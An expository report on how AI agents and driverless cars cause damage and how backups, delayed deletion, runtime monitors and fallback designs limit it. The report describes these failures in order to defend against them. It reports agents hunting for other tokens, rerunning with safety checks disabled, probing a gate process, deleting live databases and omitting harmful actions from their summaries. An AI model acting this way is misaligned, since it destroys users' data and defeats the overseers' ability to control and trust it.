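A colleague who is not trying to finish the task may notice a risk that the person running the agent missed. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the Kiro interruption, although the news site The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer".

A second reviewer who sees only the same unclear command may add little. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). They might catch fewer if each relied on the other to check. If the second reviewer approves only the agent's access, the agent may not yet have chosen its commands, so the reviewer could approve a sensible repair without learning that it will involve a deletion.

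### Delayed deletion

Railway's 48-hour delay has covered deletions through its API since the PocketOS incident, and Replit keeps a live database for seven days after a user removes it. A delay works even if nobody recognises a bad command in advance, so approval fatigue does not weaken it. But somebody must notice the mistake before the delay ends, and the delay must cover the operation that caused the damage.

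Delayed deletion can cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon repeatedly tried to delete volumes and reported to Railway that the deletions were failing, because the volumes still appeared in the list. They were still there only because the 48-hour delay had not ended. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the data.

### When people and agents go around a barrier

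Before Cursor introduced its classifier, some of its business customers had about 40% of agent actions blocked. People tend to loosen rules that block this much. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Newer users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40%, although experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

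Agents also look for ways around barriers. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens, as the PocketOS agent did. Another agent failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with the check switched off. Trębacz and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the agent's role, since a model optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In one of Dhuri's trials, after the gate refused its requests, an agent listed the programs running on the machine, including the gate.

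How much a barrier protects therefore depends on where it is placed. A command filter covers one route to a database, but a login without permission to delete covers every route that uses it, as long as the agent can't get another login that has that permission.

When OpenAI and Anthropic refuse an agent's action, they tell the agent why and instruct it to look for a safer way. OpenAI's Codex finds an acceptable one in more than half of cases, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Both companies also stop an agent after repeated refusals. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Anthropic's Claude Code consults the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the process, which could leave a database unusable if the agent was halfway through reorganising it.

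## Undoing damage and restoring data

Even good barriers let some damage through. If an agent attempts a wrong deletion in one of every 1,000 sessions and the barriers stop 99 attempts out of 100, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day will still lose data about once every 100 days. The loss could set the company back an hour or put it out of business, depending on how well it can restore the data. Recovery also helps with causes that nobody predicted, because restoring a database works the same way whether an agent, an employee or a software fault deleted it.

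### What can be taken back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. An action is reversible if a second action can restore the exact earlier state. For example, an agent can undo creating a file by deleting it. An action is compensable if the earlier state can't be restored but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data.

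The class an action falls into can depend on the circumstances. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction works for a wrong meeting time but not for a customer's medical records, which the recipient may already have read. Changing a leaked password prevents further misuse but doesn't undo anything a stranger has already done with it.

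A fourth class contains actions that change nothing and so never need undoing, such as reading a file. Reading a file that contains a secret is an exception. By the time anyone objects, the harness has usually sent the contents to the company that runs the model, and removing the text from the agent's context does not undo the disclosure.

Zhai and colleagues argue that only better tools, not a better model, can make an action easier to undo once it has happened. For example, a tool can offer a way to cancel or leave the irreversible steps until last. Their argument holds for any single action, but a better model may take fewer harmful actions.

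Compensation can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and may not reverse every outside consequence. The agent also may not know whether there is anything to compensate for. If a payment request returns an error, the payment may still have gone through, so an agent that tries again may pay twice. The same can happen if a company restores an agent to an earlier point, because this erases the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

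*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that avoids some of these problems by controlling when each action takes effect. When an agent arranges a trip, the system makes the reservations immediately and cancels them in reverse order if the task fails. It holds confirmation emails and money transfers until the whole task has succeeded. Holding them is safer than correcting them afterwards, but it doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue.

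### A filesystem with an undo function

Files on the user's machine are easier to protect, because software there can keep the old versions. Existing tools do this only partly. Git tracks selected files inside a project, and an agent can delete the folder that holds Git's history. Claude Code has a rewind function, but according to Anthropic's documentation it does not cover files changed by shell commands.

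Zhong and colleagues, who found that 40% of the reported cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, built a filesystem called YoloFS to close these gaps. It runs on Linux, between the agent and the ordinary disk, and works in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stages the changes, which means it writes them to a separate store and leaves the original files alone. If the command deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk.
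2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
4. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the disk, discards them or leaves them staged for later. The agent cannot commit or discard its own work.

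Staging cannot undo the reading of a secret, so when a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The rule is attached to the file, so it applies whichever command the agent uses. In the researchers' speed tests, reading and writing large files took almost exactly as long as on the ordinary filesystem.

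YoloFS was tested with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent was not told to look for damage, but it noticed and undid it in eight tasks. For example, when a code-formatting program also deleted two documentation files, the agent restored the previous snapshot and then read the program to find out why. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program first and consulted the user.

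In the remaining three tasks with YoloFS, the agent saw the changes but accepted them because they seemed to fit the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults for a live system, and a repair tool reset two settings files. All these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

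The tests don't show how many users would have done so, because no person reviewed the changes. A list of deleted files is easier to judge than the commands that most of Anthropic's testers wrongly approved, but a user may skim a long list just as carelessly.

The sample was also small, and eight out of 11 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot. The damage also always came from a command with an unexpected effect, whereas an agent that decides to delete a folder will expect it to be gone. The agents that deleted original spreadsheets as clutter in Jones and colleagues' experiments would probably have accepted the result, leaving only the user to object.

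On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Each task involved a single operation, so the results are weak evidence of how YoloFS would perform on long projects.

A filesystem cannot stage changes to cloud services, websites or databases on other machines. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume with a web request, which changed no local file. YoloFS might have stopped the agent from reading the token, but only if reading the file that contained it had required permission.

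### Agents that repair their own damage

Where no snapshot exists, somebody has to work out a repair. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well an agent could do this after causing harm, and first studied what people want from a repair. A language model wrote 775 scenarios in which an agent had done harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices. Their explanations were the basis for eight rating criteria, which 230 people then used to judge 1,130 pairs of plans.

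People preferred plans that were fast and focused on the core problem. With the other ratings held equal, each extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29% for speed and about 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for comprehensiveness. The other five qualities, including likelihood of success and avoidance of new harm, had no clear effect.

Designing repairs around these preferences alone would be risky. The raters were judging imaginary problems, and someone who had really lost data would surely care whether a plan was likely to work. A hasty restore can also overwrite files that a specialist might have recovered. The raters often disagreed, too. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, though vague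 plans or careless rating could have the same effect.

They then built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that drafted ten recovery plans and carried out the one a second model selected. The second model was either GPT-4.1, with the eight qualities as instructions, or a much smaller model trained on the 1,130 human judgements. They tested the agent on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated desktop. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private details in a public Slack channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access and sends the file to the right channel, but anyone who has read the message still knows what it contained.

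Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same repair and chose the better one. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the agent with the trained model to plain Sonnet 4.5 in 67% of comparisons, and the agent with written instructions in 61%, where 50% would mean no difference. So choosing among several plans helps, but these figures don't measure how often any of the agents fully repaired the harm.

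The agents also had the advantage of knowing that harm had occurred, which many agents in the public reports did not seem to notice.

A repair can also do more damage than the original mistake. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how this happened at DataTalks.Club. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a stored list of what exists. The list was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates and supplied the old list for comparison. The agent put that list into use and ran a command to destroy everything on it, including the live database. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally.

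### Recovery point and recovery time

Restoring from a backup is simpler than improvising a repair if the company has planned for it. The contingency planning guide from NIST, the US standards agency, uses two targets. The recovery point objective is how much recent data, measured in time, the company can accept losing when it restores its latest copy. The recovery time objective is how long a system can stay down before the effects become unacceptable.

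Consider a shop that takes 50 orders an hour, day and night. At 4:40 pm, an agent deletes the order database.

| | Daily copy at midnight | Hourly copy on the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last copy | 16 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Orders lost | About 833 | About 33 |
| Average loss if the deletion can come at any time | 600 | 25 |
| Largest possible loss | 1,200 | 50 |

In the table, each copy is ready immediately. If a copy takes 20 minutes to make, a deletion at 4:10 pm interrupts the 4 pm copy, so the shop has to use the 3 pm copy and loses about 58 orders. If restoring the data then takes three hours, the shop misses another 150 orders, however recent its copy is. Shorter targets cost more to meet, so NIST advises weighing that cost against the cost of the disruption.

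Frequent copies are little use if the shop discards them too soon. If it keeps only its last 24 hourly copies, and an agent overwrites customer addresses for two days before anyone notices, every copy will contain the damage. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, reviewed 19 of the company's recovery efforts and found that the hardest involved losses discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, gives the example of keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

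### Copies that one mistake cannot reach

Many companies keep several live copies of a database that update one another automatically. This replication protects against a broken disk, but Google warns that it is no substitute for a backup, because it also repeats a wrong deletion in every copy, usually before anyone can intervene. A backup stored on the same volume as the data is just as weak a protection. In the earlier fault tree, storing it there made permanent loss a hundred times as likely.

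A backup in another building can survive a fire, but an agent with the right login could delete it from anywhere. The backup therefore also needs a separate account, with a login that the agent cannot find. The NCSC recommends that no customer account, even an administrator's, be able to destroy backups. Any exceptional deletion would need approval through another channel agreed in advance, such as a telephone call.

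A service can also block every change to a copy until a date set when the copy is made. The NCSC recommends this to protect against attackers, but it works equally well against an agent's mistakes, since no command can delete the copy before then. The drawbacks are the cost of storage and a conflict with privacy. If a customer asks a company to erase their records, they will remain in the locked copy until that date.

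Delayed deletion is a compromise. Google reports that the delay is commonly 15 to 60 days and that people notice most problems within 60 days. Railway's delay is only 48 hours, so if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening, the delay could run out before anyone returns to work on Monday. The NCSC therefore also wants the service to send an alert by a route that still works if the customer's systems are down.

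### UniSuper

In May 2024, the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost a large part of its computing systems to a configuration error at Google. No AI was involved. The fund managed more than A$135 billion for some 647,000 members.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud, a group of servers reserved for UniSuper. They left one field blank, so the tool set a default term of one year, after which the system would delete the private cloud automatically. Customers who request a deletion get a warning first, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning. As with Railway's API, the safeguard covered only one of the ways a deletion could happen.

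The deletion also removed the duplicates UniSuper had kept of its systems. In a joint statement on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) and Google said the duplicates were in two "geographies". Google later referred to two zones within one region, and said the deletion affected one of UniSuper's private clouds, not its whole account.

The two accounts also differ on which backups saved the data. According to the joint statement, UniSuper had backups with another provider, which reduced the data loss and made the restoration much easier. In its own account, Google credits backups in its storage service in the same region and backup software from another company. Google had an interest in showing that its storage had survived, but both accounts could be true if the teams used both sets of backups.

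The deletion didn't reach Google's storage service, so UniSuper might not have lost everything even without its outside copy. But UniSuper couldn't have known beforehand that the deletion would stop there. An outside copy is useful because it survives however far the provider's mistake extends. If the error had removed the whole account, UniSuper would have had only that copy left.

Recovery was slow even with the backups. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, members could not use the fund's online services for nine days. The teams had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, along with their network and security settings, before the restored data could be used.

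### Restore drills

A company can find out how long a recovery takes by practising one. It may also find that the backup is empty, that there aren't enough machines to load it, or that nobody on duty has the password. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a drill by whether the data is intact and whether the company met its targets for recovery point and recovery time. The drill should also include restoring the applications that use the data, since this took much of the work at UniSuper.

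Google lost a significant amount of Gmail data in February 2011. Its engineers restored the messages from tape, which the fault in the live system had not affected. Google had rehearsed restoring data many times, so the engineers could estimate how long the work would take, and they recovered more than 99% of the data within that time.

Smaller organisations can automate the test. Since the DataTalks.Club deletion, a program has built a new database from the latest backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, then keeps the copy as a spare until the next night. A row count would not reveal that an agent had replaced real records with false ones, but comparing a few known records with their expected contents could catch this.

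## Designing what a system does when it fails

Restoring data repairs damage after a failure, but engineers can also limit the damage in advance by choosing what a system will do when something goes wrong. A table saw can hurt someone only while its blade is turning, so cutting the power soon makes it harmless. But an aircraft in flight is dangerous because of its height and speed, and switching everything off would leave the pilots unable to control either.

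A safe state has to stay acceptably safe with little or no further control, and an aircraft in flight has no such state. Two parts of the same plant may need opposite safe states. If the power fails, a spring should usually close the valve that feeds fuel to a burner but open the valve that supplies cooling water.

Designers have four main options:

| Fallback | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
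| Stop | A saw cuts the power to its blade | Standing still does little harm here |
| Continue at reduced function | An airliner that has lost one engine flies to a nearby airport | The system can tell what still works |
| Hand over to a simpler system | A backup computer steers a car clear of a junction | The backup does not share the fault |
| Hand over to a person | A car requests help from a remote operator | The person has enough time and information |

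One system may have several responses to failure. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes the five "degraded states" that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, defined for its cars. With a harmless fault, a car finished its shift. With a more serious one, it completed its trip under stricter limits and then went in for repair. In the third state, it had to pull over. In the fourth, a secondary driving system brought it gradually to a stop away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, when the main driving system had failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

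Handing over to a person often demands a lot of that person, even if it may seem the most cautious option. According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), after a privately owned driverless car stops, a remote operator must understand the situation inside and outside the car, check that the cause of the stop is gone and plan a way back into traffic. The operator may be responsible for several cars and may have had little to do until the call came. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect them to become less common with experience.

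### The fallback with the least expected harm

A reasonable rule is to choose the fallback with the least expected harm in the current situation. For each fallback, engineers multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and add up the results.

Suppose a car loses one of its sensors on a motorway. In this invented example, stopping in its lane carries a 1-in-100 chance of a crash, and driving slowly to the next exit carries a 1-in-1,000 chance. If the crashes would be equally bad, driving on is ten times safer. If the same car has the same fault on a quiet side street, stopping might carry only a 1-in-100,000 chance, while driving on past parked cars and pedestrians still carries a 1-in-1,000 chance, so stopping is 100 times safer.

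Severity can also change the answer. If a crash on the way to the exit were 20 times as bad as a crash caused by stopping on the motorway, stopping would be the better choice, because 20/1,000 is more than 1/100.

The car has to apply this rule when its sensors or software may already be wrong. Engineers therefore usually work out the best fallback for each type of situation beforehand, so that the car only has to identify which situation it is in. If it misidentifies the situation, it will choose the wrong fallback.

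An estimate of harm that is right for one car may be wrong for a fleet, as in the San Francisco blackout, so a company also has to include the harm from many of its cars making the same choice at once.

### What "minimal risk" means for a driverless car

SAE J3016 prescribes a minimal risk condition for a car that cannot finish its trip, but this condition may be less safe than its name suggests. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may not be the lowest available.

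How a system reaches a minimal risk condition also matters. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may end in a minimal risk condition, but any other manoeuvre may do so too.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to an assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. It collects public reports of cases where they could not. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis stopped and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in the city and obstructed an ambulance crew. The researchers want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other officials. That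 could have helped the ambulance crew, but it would not help when a car stops on a motorway with no official nearby.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

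Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause. Its analysis, which Cruise published with some details removed, gives the times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian:

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
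| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The software's response depended on the type of collision. After a frontal impact with a person, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Instead, it registered a side impact, so it moved the car to the outermost lane and stopped there. It located the impact from the positions of nearby objects just before contact, when the relevant laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

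The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even after a side impact. However, its map misplaced the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The dragging therefore resulted from both the map error and the error about the collision.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As in the Warsaw landing, the parts worked but the design did not suit the situation. The collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it made no difference that the software had stopped recognising the pedestrian. But it had no similar precaution for when it was unsure where she was. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them.

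Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath.

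The expected-harm rule supports waiting. If running over a person and being hit by another vehicle would be equally bad, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is under it is smaller than the chance that another vehicle will hit it while it waits. If the chance of being hit is 1 in 10,000 for a short wait on a city street, the probability that nobody is underneath must be above 99.99% before the car moves. The car's software can't justify that much confidence when the car has just hit something and lost track of it.

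Tandon and colleagues list the case among stopping incidents, but Exponent's timeline shows that the car did the additional harm by moving again. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move off quickly because they had been criticized for blocking traffic. Less than two months earlier, about ten had stopped together in the city's North Beach district. Koopman has no direct evidence of this motive, but if he is right, this is another example of a remedy for one kind of harm causing a different one.

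Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. It told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that after some collisions a car might try to pull over when it should have stayed still.

### Runtime assurance

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a simple comparison of wheel speeds, which required no knowledge that she was there. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Engineers can deliberately build such checks into a system, an approach called runtime assurance.

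The best-known fallback design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, which could be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A second, simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. The approach suits AI because nobody can test a neural network on every possible input, but the monitor and the simple controller can be small enough to check.

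For example, suppose an AI system drives a shuttle bus at speed v, and the fallback controller can only brake, with deceleration a. If it takes a time t for the monitor to react and the brakes to engage, the bus needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 2 + 10 = 12 metres. If an obstacle is ahead and the AI has not braked, the monitor must take over while the obstacle is still at least 12 metres away. It can do this without any information about why the AI has not braked.

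This protection depends on having enough time. If the delay grows to one second, the bus needs 20 metres to stop. The fallback must also work in the actual conditions. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the bus needs 22 metres. If the monitor still waits until the obstacle is 12 metres away, the bus will hit it at about 7 metres per second.

The monitor also needs reliable information. If it uses the same mistaken obstacle map as the AI, it won't switch in time. Cruise's collision software had this weakness because it relied on the object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A more sensitive monitor could switch earlier, but the bus would then brake unnecessarily more often, which is dangerous in traffic.

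Suppose the AI heads for an accident once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one such case in 100, and the fallback fails in one of every 100 cases that the monitor catches. If these failures are independent, about 2% of the dangerous cases end in an accident, or one in 50,000 hours. Engineers can achieve this rate without making the AI more reliable. But if fog makes the AI and the monitor fail together, the rate could be much higher.

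A database has no stopping distance, so a company applying the design to a software agent needs another way to decide which states are recoverable. It could count data as recoverable only if there is a recent, tested backup that the agent cannot reach. The monitor would allow a deletion only while such a backup exists, and the fallback would be to refuse the command. This rule would have blocked the PocketOS deletion regardless of the agent's assumptions about the volume. It would not help with a sent email or a leaked secret, which a backup cannot undo.

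Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's tool calls, credential requests and outgoing messages through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. The response should depend on how serious the risk is. The system might log more detail, pause the agent, request a person's confirmation, block the action or isolate the agent completely. They suggest measuring how many serious actions the checkpoint misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to detect and contain a problem.

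### An orderly stop for a software agent

Sometimes a company has to stop an agent altogether. Suppose an agent is moving old orders to an archive at night and has blocked new orders while it works. If someone ends its process then, the block may stay in place. A shop that takes 50 orders an hour would lose 500 orders in the ten hours before staff arrive, even if no data is missing.

An orderly stop finishes or rolls back the current change, leaves the service running, keeps the records and reports plainly what happened.

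Databases make the rollback easier with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose the agent archives 10,000 orders in batches of 500, each in its own transaction. If the agent is stopped during the seventh batch, the database undoes that batch, so 3,000 orders are in the archive and the other 7,000 are where they were. If the agent had used one transaction for the whole job, stopping it near the end would have undone nearly all of the work.

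A transaction usually covers only one database. If the archive is a separate system, the agent should copy a batch, check the copy and only then delete the originals. An interruption may then leave some orders in both places, but duplicates are much easier to fix than missing orders. Once the data is consistent, the stop procedure can lift the block on new orders and restart anything else the agent paused.

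An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should carry out this procedure. The company may be stopping the agent because its judgement has failed, and asking it to clean up would give it another chance to do damage. At DataTalks.Club, the agent destroyed the live database when it was supposed to be removing duplicates. The harness should immediately stop the agent from starting new changes, allow a short time for the current one to finish or roll back, and then end the process. Operating systems close programs in a similar way, first requesting that they exit and then forcing them to if necessary.

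Waiting is the wrong choice if the current change is causing the harm. If an agent is permanently deleting 200 live records a second, it will delete another 6,000 during a 30-second wait. The harness should cut off the agent's access at once, because a half-finished deletion is better than a complete one. The company needs both an orderly stop and an immediate one, and a rule for choosing between them.

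The log of commands and results should be stored where the agent can't alter it, and the stop procedure must not erase it. The people who need the record also have to know it exists. Cruise's full video of the collision became available at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system did not alert anyone until it had processed all the car's other data. Staff received the link at 6:28 am.

The report should state what the agent changed, what it left unfinished and what is still unknown. The harness should compile it from the log, because Jha and colleagues found that agents often leave harmful actions out of their own summaries.

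Cruise's dealings with officials show why giving them a recording of a failure does not replace telling them what happened. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and other officials on 3 October. Its staff played the full video, or tried to, but did not point out the dragging. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but Cruise and its owner were the firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators.

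### What laws and standards require

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a system classed as high-risk must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

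Neither article defines which state is safe, so the provider has to work that out for each use. For a system that controls part of a water supply, a halt that cuts off the water is unlikely to be safe.

Companies do not have to comply with these articles yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The earlier date applies to AI used in critical infrastructure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

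Even then, these articles would not cover many of the systems in recent incidents. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would not normally count as high-risk, and cars have their own approval rules.

Governments have so far mostly issued advice on AI in industrial control. In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in systems that run facilities such as power plants and waterworks. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations.

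Rules for driverless cars are more specific. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The main one is No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). It relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use.

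In one table, the drafters also proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Smith, who expected SAE J3016 to adopt the same term, called the change unfortunate. The new term is more accurate because it doesn't imply that the risk is as low as possible. But it sets no limit on the remaining risk, and Smith wants the standard to set one.

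The reporting requirements may have a similar gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached the required condition but stopped in an unsafe place. If the final text still has this gap, a stop in the middle lane of a ring road, as in Wuhan, might count as a successful fallback.

Existing rules also say little about what should happen after a car has stopped. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Part of the international standard ISO 23793 always requires a person to be involved. But if the fault persists, or the car can still drive with reduced ability, the rules leave the procedure largely to the manufacturer.

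Even the EU rule might not have kept Cruise's car still, because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second and, according to its software, had not yet reached its minimal risk condition.

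## Training a system to ask first and preserve what exists

Barriers, backups and fallback controllers work from outside the agent. Developers can also try to give the agent itself a reason to be cautious, either by making it unsure enough of its own judgement to consult a person or by reducing its reward when it damages things its task does not mention. Researchers first developed both ideas for simple simulated agents. AI companies now train their coding agents towards similar behaviour by more direct methods.

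### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that works for a person but does not know exactly how much a planned action is worth to them. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off. U is the action's value to the person, and switching off has a value of 0.

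| Robot's choice | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Announce the plan and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A person who always chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person's decision gives it information about U, which a random shutdown would not.

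### Asking before a deletion

Waiting has no penalty in the original game, but in practice a question interrupts someone. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a volume that is probably an unused test copy. Deleting it is worth +10 if it is unused and −200 if it is live. The person being asked always knows which it is, and asking reduces the payoff by c.

| Choice | Agent puts the danger at 0.1 | Agent puts the danger at 0.01 |
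|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9 |
| Leave the volume alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 × 10 − c = 9 − c | 0.99 × 10 − c = 9.9 − c |

If the probability that the volume is live is 0.1, the agent should ask when the loss from asking is less than 9, and otherwise leave the volume alone. If the probability is 0.01, it should ask only when that loss is less than 2, the expected loss from deleting without asking (0.01 × the loss of 200 from deleting a live volume). An agent certain that the volume is unused has no reason to ask.

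Overconfidence can therefore lead an agent to act without asking. Suppose asking reduces the payoff by 3 and the true danger is 0.1, but the agent estimates it at 0.01. It deletes the volume and expects to gain 7.9, but the average result is −11. Asking would have gained 6, so the error loses 17 per deletion on average. The opposite error loses much less. If the true danger is 0.01 and the agent estimates it at 0.1, it asks needlessly and gains 6.9 instead of 7.9.

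Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, encouraging a robot to wait reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. It is therefore important for agents to estimate danger well, but most of those that Rabanser and colleagues tested were poor judges of their own work.

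### When the person makes mistakes

The result also depends on the person's judgement. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the person knows the action's value and the robot does not. A real user who sees only a volume's ID may know less than the agent, so a useful question has to include what the agent has found out.

Suppose the person in the example is as careless as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment and approves 86% of the bad deletions and all of the good ones. At a danger of 0.1, asking is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.86 × 200, or about −8, even before counting the inconvenience of asking. The agent would do better to leave the volume alone. Asking is better than leaving it alone only if the person approves fewer than 45% of the bad deletions.

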